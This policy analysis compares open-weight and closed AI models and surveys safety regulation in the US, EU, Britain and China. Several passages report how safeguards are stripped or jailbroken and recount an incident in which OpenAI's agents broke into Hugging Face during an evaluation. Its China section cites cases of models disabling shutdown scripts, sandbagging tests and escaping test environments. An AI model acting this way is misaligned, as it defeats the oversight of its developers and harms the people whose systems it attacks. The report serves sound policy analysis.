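A model with weaker safeguards may be closed, meaning that people can use it only through its developer's servers. For example, FAR.AI broke the safeguards on Google's closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. But researchers have mostly measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In December 2025, AISI estimated that lag at four to eight months, based on other groups' data.

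### How researchers calculate the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model's test score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index of general capability. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily and drops when a better open model comes out, so a figure for release day is a low point.

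The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the most capable models by an average of four months since January. The difference in ability was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates models' abilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the test results, then converts them to a scale where 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten.

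DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model that CAISI tested in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on this scale, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

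### Why the estimates differ

On the tests that DeepSeek reported, the same model looked only two months behind. A developer can choose tests on which its model does well, and the questions from a public test may have been in the model's training data. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that aren't public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

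The lag also depends on the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of mathematics problems, which left little room for a gap to show. On a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 32% and GPT-5.5 about 71%.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading public models in tests of building web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, in 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws. The strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

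In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models' hacking ability using two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

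CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later Epoch AI study that assessed the newer GLM-5.3, found that open models were further behind in hacking than in general capability. One possible reason for the difference is that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had only matched a closed model from February, before those jumps. Open models that keep improving at their usual rate take longer to catch up after a sudden jump.

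In the most recent government result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the open model matched a closed one from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | General capability | 4–8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | about 8 |
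| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general capability | about 3 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated networks | 4–5 |

The best-supported range for hacking is four to seven months, because three groups using different tests got similar results. AISI measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so this gap narrowed and has since roughly held. It is less clear whether the gap in general capability is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months in October 2025 and four the following May. None of these figures measures how long dangerous biological skills take to spread.

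The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and added that "the months are denser now", because models improve more in each one.

### What happens to safeguards when the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's filters and monitoring, as theft of the weights would. The developer also can't recall private copies or close the accounts of people who run them.

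Refusal training remains in the weights, but users can remove it. One technique, abliteration, suppresses the internal activity that leads a model to refuse. CAISI did not try such techniques when it tested GLM-5.2's refusals, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Attackers often need little effort to get help from models with weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models.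 They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the government tests of other Chinese open models had similar results.

### Protections that can survive release

Filtering the training data can still help after release, because it leaves less dangerous skill in the model for anyone to unlock. Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated networks, so a great deal of skill remained. Measuring the cut's effect would require comparing the model with a version trained on all the data. Hacking skill is also hard to filter out because it draws so much on ordinary programming. Filtering may work better for narrower knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen.

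Another option is staged release, in which a developer gives a few users access before everyone else, or runs the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot then published the weights. The eleven days between launch and planned publication were long enough for testers to find the problem, but Moonshot had little time to fix it and no obligation to wait.

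Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported in August. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues had warned that the model had significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to attackers.

### Buying time

Suppose a closed model with strong safeguards appears in January and an equally capable model with no safeguards appears in July. The first model's safeguards give society six months to prepare, though they don't remove the danger. During that time, software companies can use the January model to find and fix flaws in their products, and their customers can install the fixes. If this takes nine months, attackers will be able to use the July model against unrepaired software for three months, until October. The calculation is the same as for a developer's own safeguards, except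 that the lag between the two models replaces the warning time.

Defenders may get less than the full six months. If someone steals the January model's weights or finds an easy jailbreak in March, defenders will have had only two months. They also lose much of the benefit if the developer doesn't let them use the model.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after the Mythos Preview announcement.

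The head start was probably longer than four months. Fasano and colleagues write that both models are strong at building complete exploits, but Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is at the level of closed models from early 2026, which predate Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro had probably caught up with Mythos Preview by November, since it matched a newer Anthropic model. That would make the head start about seven months at most.

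*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers, and defenders need time to deliver fixes as well as to write them.

So many critical vulnerabilities came to light in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took reports of strained emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. But the strain also suggests that much of the preparation was unfinished when the open models arrived.

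### The case for releasing weights anyway

Open weights also have benefits. AISI notes that organisations can run such models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to their own work, and rely on them not to change. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run, though this helps attackers too. A full run of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

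Outsiders can examine an open model without permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, whereas METR had to let four American companies decide which of their private information it could publish. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

Open models can help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them to fight off the attack by OpenAI's agents. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems.

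Whether these benefits outweigh the risks probably depends on the danger. A software company can use a hacking model to find and fix its own flaws, though perhaps not before attackers exploit them. A population exposed to a new pathogen can't be protected as quickly, so publishing a model that could help make one is harder to justify. The risk also depends on what is already available, because the first open model to reach a dangerous level adds far more risk than the second, and its developer can't reverse the decision to publish it.

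### Distillation and chips

American policy may change the lag, since the leading open models are Chinese. One dispute is about distillation, training a model on another model's answers, which lets a developer copy some abilities without working out how to create them. Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why it was so far behind on exploits. One possible reason is that closed models often refuse hacking requests, which leaves few good answers to copy. If so, their safeguards also slow the spread of the skills they block, and a crackdown on distillation would mostly delay other skills, such as ordinary coding.

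The other dispute is about advanced chips, which the United States restricts China from buying. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, though the lag might be shorter if they had more chips. Tighter limits would probably lengthen the lag, but slowly, because developers can keep using the chips they already have.

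Restrictions on China can have only a limited effect while American companies also publish weights. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model on 3 December, matched a score that a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. Even if Chinese developers had never published weights, the lag on Raschka's measure would have been about six months instead of three.

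## What do the United States, the European Union and Britain require?

From January 2027, a large developer that violates its own safety framework will be breaking the law in both California and New York. In Britain, these frameworks are only voluntary commitments. The European Union imposes its own duties on developers and can order them to withdraw a model. The US federal government has no general law on AI safety, but in June 2026 it forced one of the world's most capable models off the market three days after launch.

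| | California and New York | US federal government | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers using over 10^26 operations to train a model; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Developers that volunteer models with strong hacking skills | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Only volunteers |
| Must safeguards match capability? | Only as far as the company's own framework requires | No | Yes, but the company proposes the risk limits | No |
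| Who checks? | State offices receive reports; attorneys general enforce | Federal agencies, by agreement | The European Commission's AI Office | AI Security Institute, by agreement |
| Does internal use count? | Yes, in confidential summaries | Only if the developer offers access | Partly | No |
| Can anyone stop a release? | No | Not under the June order, but export controls did so once | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | No |

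*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds the same four duties in all of them: developers must write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess the dangers of their models and take steps to reduce them. The schemes differ more on which models and dangers they cover. CSIS concluded that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state.

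### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework setting out its capability thresholds and safeguards, review it every year, and publish any changes within 30 days. It must also report on each new model before release. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* also lists a duty not to lie about catastrophic risks or compliance with the framework.

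California's law sets no minimum standard for handling catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. If xAI's framework contains a target of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, the state can hold xAI to it under the law. A company that set a weaker target, such as one in two, could comply more easily.

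SB 53 covers internal deployment. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summaries aren't public, and they only have to cover assessments the developer has made, so a developer that does few assessments will have little to report.

New York's RAISE Act is nearly the same as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and model reports as identical in the two states. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York and 15 days in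 California. New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting rules.

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The fines probably matter less to the leading developers than the embarrassment of a public case.

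Neither state requires developers to hire an outside evaluator. Legislators in both states included that requirement in drafts but later removed it. Illinois, the third state to pass such a law, kept the requirement. California has since adopted separate laws on independent audits. The governor's office calls them the first standards of their kind in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

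All these state laws could be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them with a lighter national law. Congress had not passed one by autumn.

### How SB 53 missed the Hugging Face attack

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. People might expect a frontier AI law to bring this kind of event to light.

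The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained when the law passed that theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that means mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The definition also covers models that deceive their developers in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Mission Local reports that this category applies only outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated.

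A shorter reporting deadline would have changed little. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, two days after the alert that began its investigation. Counting from that alert, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 22 July and California's 15-day deadline on 3 August. New York's reporting period can start earlier, once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and an OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May. But each state's deadline applies only if the incident meets its legal definition, and New York's also requires death or injury for most loss-of-control cases.

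The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of the law, but it is an unusual cybersecurity incident when agents break into another company without their developer's knowledge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this difficulty, arguing that the state has no systematic way of checking compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the hack after OpenAI made it public.

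Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have worked better and would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. It is less clear whether it would have prevented the attack. A yearly audit could easily have missed the seven weeks of warning signs, though a good auditor might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the reasoning of agents in its hacking tests. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has called for strengthening SB 53.

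*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, is the fullest study of how California is putting the law into practice. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a bargain in which companies design their own protections and disclose the evidence for them, while the government gains the means to check their claims. They see this as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because the law produces evidence that later laws can use. They also write that previously hypothetical risks were documented in the year after SB 53 passed, including models finding unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases.

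They call the law "a critical first step" and say California still has to do three things: increase the number of people able to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The first two belong to the "verify" part of "trust but verify", so after a year California had mostly the "trust" part. Officials also still had to decide which companies the policies should cover and how detailed a framework should be. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in these decisions. One now works for the Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

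### The federal order of June 2026

The Trump administration came to office opposed to regulating AI, but it reconsidered because of Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws, announced in April 2026. Officials discussed requiring models to pass a government review before release, but the order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made the review voluntary.

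It gave agencies 60 days to set up a scheme with three steps. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how much hacking skill makes a system a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies feared delays to their products, and that opposition to the draft had been attributed to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. OpenAI reportedly supported it.

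Thirty days is enough to find some problems, as SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's trained refusals in less than three weeks. But the order covers only hacking, so the ability to help design a pathogen, or a tendency to evade its developer's control, would not bring a model under it. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is set at the right level.

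The order doesn't require any safeguards, and its section on frontier models states that it does not authorize compulsory licences. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either version without a licence. The ban covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended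 access to both versions for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later explained, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models, including Kimi K2.7, which no government could recall.

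This account comes from the company under investigation, and the government has not published its own evidence. Commerce also had some reason to be concerned. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and a narrow bypass might have led to a wider one.

Commerce relied on export rules as its legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence to export a particular item, and it has often done this for chips bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found that the method was familiar but had not been applied so broadly before, since earlier letters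 had concerned specific foreign parties.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two main doubts about whether the rules extend that far. One is that the provision Commerce cited is about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly everyone in the world who wasn't an American citizen or resident, and it named no military use.

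The other is about the word "export". Under the rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the weights or the code, and Commerce itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay counters that giving a foreigner a finished piece of ordinary software isn't an export of this kind, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The argument for control is much stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights directly.

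A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the dispute had gone far. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. According to Bove (2026) in *Fortune*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

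So the federal government can stop a release, at least for a few weeks, if a company complies. But no developer could have prepared for the way it used this power. There was no published threshold, and Anthropic had already let the government and Britain's AI Security Institute attack the safeguards before launch. In July, FAR.AI found Fable 5 far harder to break than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or xAI's Grok 4.5, yet the government issued no similar order for either model. Developers might conclude that strong safeguards offer little protection against a suspension.

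Anthropic objected to the method, but it wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. The US government took a gentler approach with OpenAI that month, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the widest binding duties of the three. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Under Article 55, developers must test these models, including by attacking them. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

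A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies. In the Code's safety chapter, signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must define in advance, in measurable terms where possible, which levels of risk they will not accept, and leave a margin for error. Of all these rules, this comes closest to requiring developers to have safeguards in place before they are needed. It also addresses vagueness about risk tolerance, one of the worst weaknesses SaferAI found in the companies' frameworks.

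However, the developer still proposes the limits. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, which can question them. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer searches early and can't find a qualified one. The public may get only summaries, so European citizens may know less about a company's safeguards than Californians do, even if regulators in Brussels know more.

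Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not among the first signatories, and Chinese developers are mainly subject to separate rules in China.

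The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses such as recruitment.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission had held its main powers for only four months by December 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times New York's maximum for a first violation. However, developers do not need permission before they release a model in Europe.

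The European rules are weakest on internal deployment, because the Act applies to models that a company places on the European market. Signatories to the Code must consider risks throughout a model's life, including during development, so a model intended for release is partly covered before it comes out. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so it would probably have fallen outside the Act.

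### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most capable government testing bodies in the world, but it has no law to enforce. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily. That access has been enough for the institute to publish detailed findings on jailbreaks, hacking and self-copying, and to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But the institute had no power to keep any of the models it jailbroke off the market.

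In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*. It listed ten gaps in Britain's protections. Two of them were that no law gives the state access to models and that nobody has the power to stop a release.

Without a right of access, the institute is least likely to see the models that most need testing, because a developer with weak safeguards has the most reason to keep testers out. Even if the institute tested a model and found something alarming shortly before its launch, it could only ask the company to wait.

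Closing them would give Britain only limited control. A British ban would keep a model from customers in Britain, but it would not stop a criminal abroad from using that model against a British hospital. Britain's access to models also depends on decisions in Washington, as the Fable 5 suspension showed when British users lost the model along with everyone else. A right to examine models may therefore be worth more to Britain than a right to block them, because a flaw that the institute finds can be fixed for users everywhere.

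In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. By convention, the government has two months to respond to a select committee, so its reply to the ten gaps is due in January 2027.

### Have stricter rules produced safer developers?

There is little sign so far that these rules have made developers more careful. SB 53 came into force between the Future of Life Institute's last two rounds of grades, but the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hardly changed. Companies that signed the European Code didn't consistently score higher than those that refused, either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all signed, yet Mistral came last, behind Meta, which refused and came fourth.

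This is weak evidence against the laws. The institute stopped collecting material in early June, five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the Commission could fine anyone. The big developers also sell in both California and Europe, so most of them are subject to the same rules, and those rules can't explain why their grades differ.

Supporters of the American approach argue that it suits a technology that changes faster than legislators can write rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for this reason. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that disclosure leaves room to experiment and lets the state base rules on demonstrated risks. Such laws also make a voluntary practice compulsory. Companies could once stop publishing their frameworks if they found them inconvenient, and some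 never published one, but California now requires large developers to publish theirs.

The opposing case is that a company can comply fully and still be dangerous, because it chooses the standard it has to meet. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law allowed this, since companies may change their frameworks as long as they publish the changes. Punishing broken promises may also encourage companies to promise less, because it gives every developer's lawyers a reason to prefer "we may consider" to "we will". Anthropic gave other reasons for its change, and nothing it has published suggests that SB 53 was one of them.

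The Hugging Face attack exposed a simpler fault, which a state could correct without taking a side in this argument. California missed the incident because a company has to disclose almost nothing until someone has been hurt, not because the state chose disclosure over technical standards. A duty to report whenever a model breaks into an outside system without permission, including during a test, would have covered OpenAI's case and the similar ones at Anthropic, Google and Meta. Legislators could add this duty without deciding how safe a model has to be. It would still depend on the developer noticing the break-in, and in this case Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did.

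## What is known about safety measures in China?

Most public documents on AI safety in China come from the state, whereas American developers publish long safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai low grades partly because they publish so little, so the grades don't show how much these companies do in private. The evidence about them comes from government rules, tests by state-backed institutes and scattered company announcements. Much of it reaches English readers through one organisation, Concordia AI, which publishes a newsletter, its own test results and a yearly report, *State of AI Safety in China*. Anything it misses is likely to be missing from other accounts too.

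### Rules that bind

China has no comprehensive AI law. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed one that would make developers monitor and prevent catastrophic risks throughout a model's life. But AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported in spring 2026 that nobody knew whether or when the state would pass such a law. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but it creates no new duties for developers, according to the newsletter.

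China's binding rules mostly cover AI services offered to the public. Companies must file their models with the regulator and keep the models' answers within the country's content rules. These requirements let the government inspect a model, but a model that passes a check for banned political content can still help someone attack a computer network.

The rules don't require the most advanced models to undergo regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports this in its summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has studied how the rules came about. The system relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". The wording of the rules is public, but it is much harder to find out how strictly officials apply them to severe risks.

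### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

China's most detailed official statement on AI risk is a voluntary framework. TC260, the country's main standards committee for AI safety, wrote it under the guidance of the internet regulator and released it on 14 September 2026. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that the framework isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. This gives companies some reason to follow it.

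Version 2.0, from September 2025, already covered loss of control. China Daily reported that a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory said on the regulator's website that the document's aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also saw growing concern in that version about the abuse of open-source models.

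The new version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is more concrete because it draws on real events. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that did worse on purpose after detecting that they were being tested. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, though TC260 names no company. The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people may lose the ability to predict or control where this leads. An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents.

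This is a marked change from late 2025, when, according to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules. A longer Chinese text of Wen's interview, 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says the new version draws red lines for people who download and use open models. These red lines are advisory, so they may guide honest companies but won't deter someone who downloads a model to commit a crime.

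In a paper summarised by AI Safety in China, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University wrote that China lacked adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track where they spread. They proposed a permanent assessment centre that would sort models into three tiers by capability and reach. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the government may adopt some kind of tiered system.

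Biology is less prominent among the changes. TC260's preface highlights cyberattacks, dangers spreading into the physical world and self-improvement, and Wen's account of what is new focuses on agents and robots. AI Safety in China reported on 10 September that the internet regulator had separately flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. There is far less public detail about how Chinese developers should stop a model from helping with a pathogen than about how they should manage an agent.

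### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence to export AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft also covers top-ranked general models and advanced agents.

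The list was open for comment until 15 November, but *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, immediately required companies to register before transferring or licensing any of the listed technologies abroad. Companies must name the recipient and the intended use. This requirement lasts until the final list takes effect.

The proposal alarmed foreign companies that depend on Chinese open models. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson then explained how the rules would treat different ways of reaching foreign users (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

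| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The technology is already public | Exempt |
| The developer publishes it as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| Users reach it through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | Not covered |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | Near-automatic licence possible |
| The developer installs it locally for users abroad | Licence required |

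This order is almost backwards for preventing misuse, because a developer faces more scrutiny for installing a model for one identifiable foreign customer than for releasing the weights to everyone. It makes more sense if the main aims are to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands and support open-source development, although the spokesperson also cited the danger of hacking tools reaching criminals.

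The ban on malicious-code technology could be stricter than a licensing requirement, because a company can't get any kind of licence for a banned export. Its effect depends largely on whether officials apply it only to specialised hacking tools or also to general models that are good at hacking. GLM-5.3, for example, can build working attacks on a web browser, but Z.ai sells it as a general model. The spokesperson said that companies could still export the great majority of AI technology freely, which supports the narrower interpretation.

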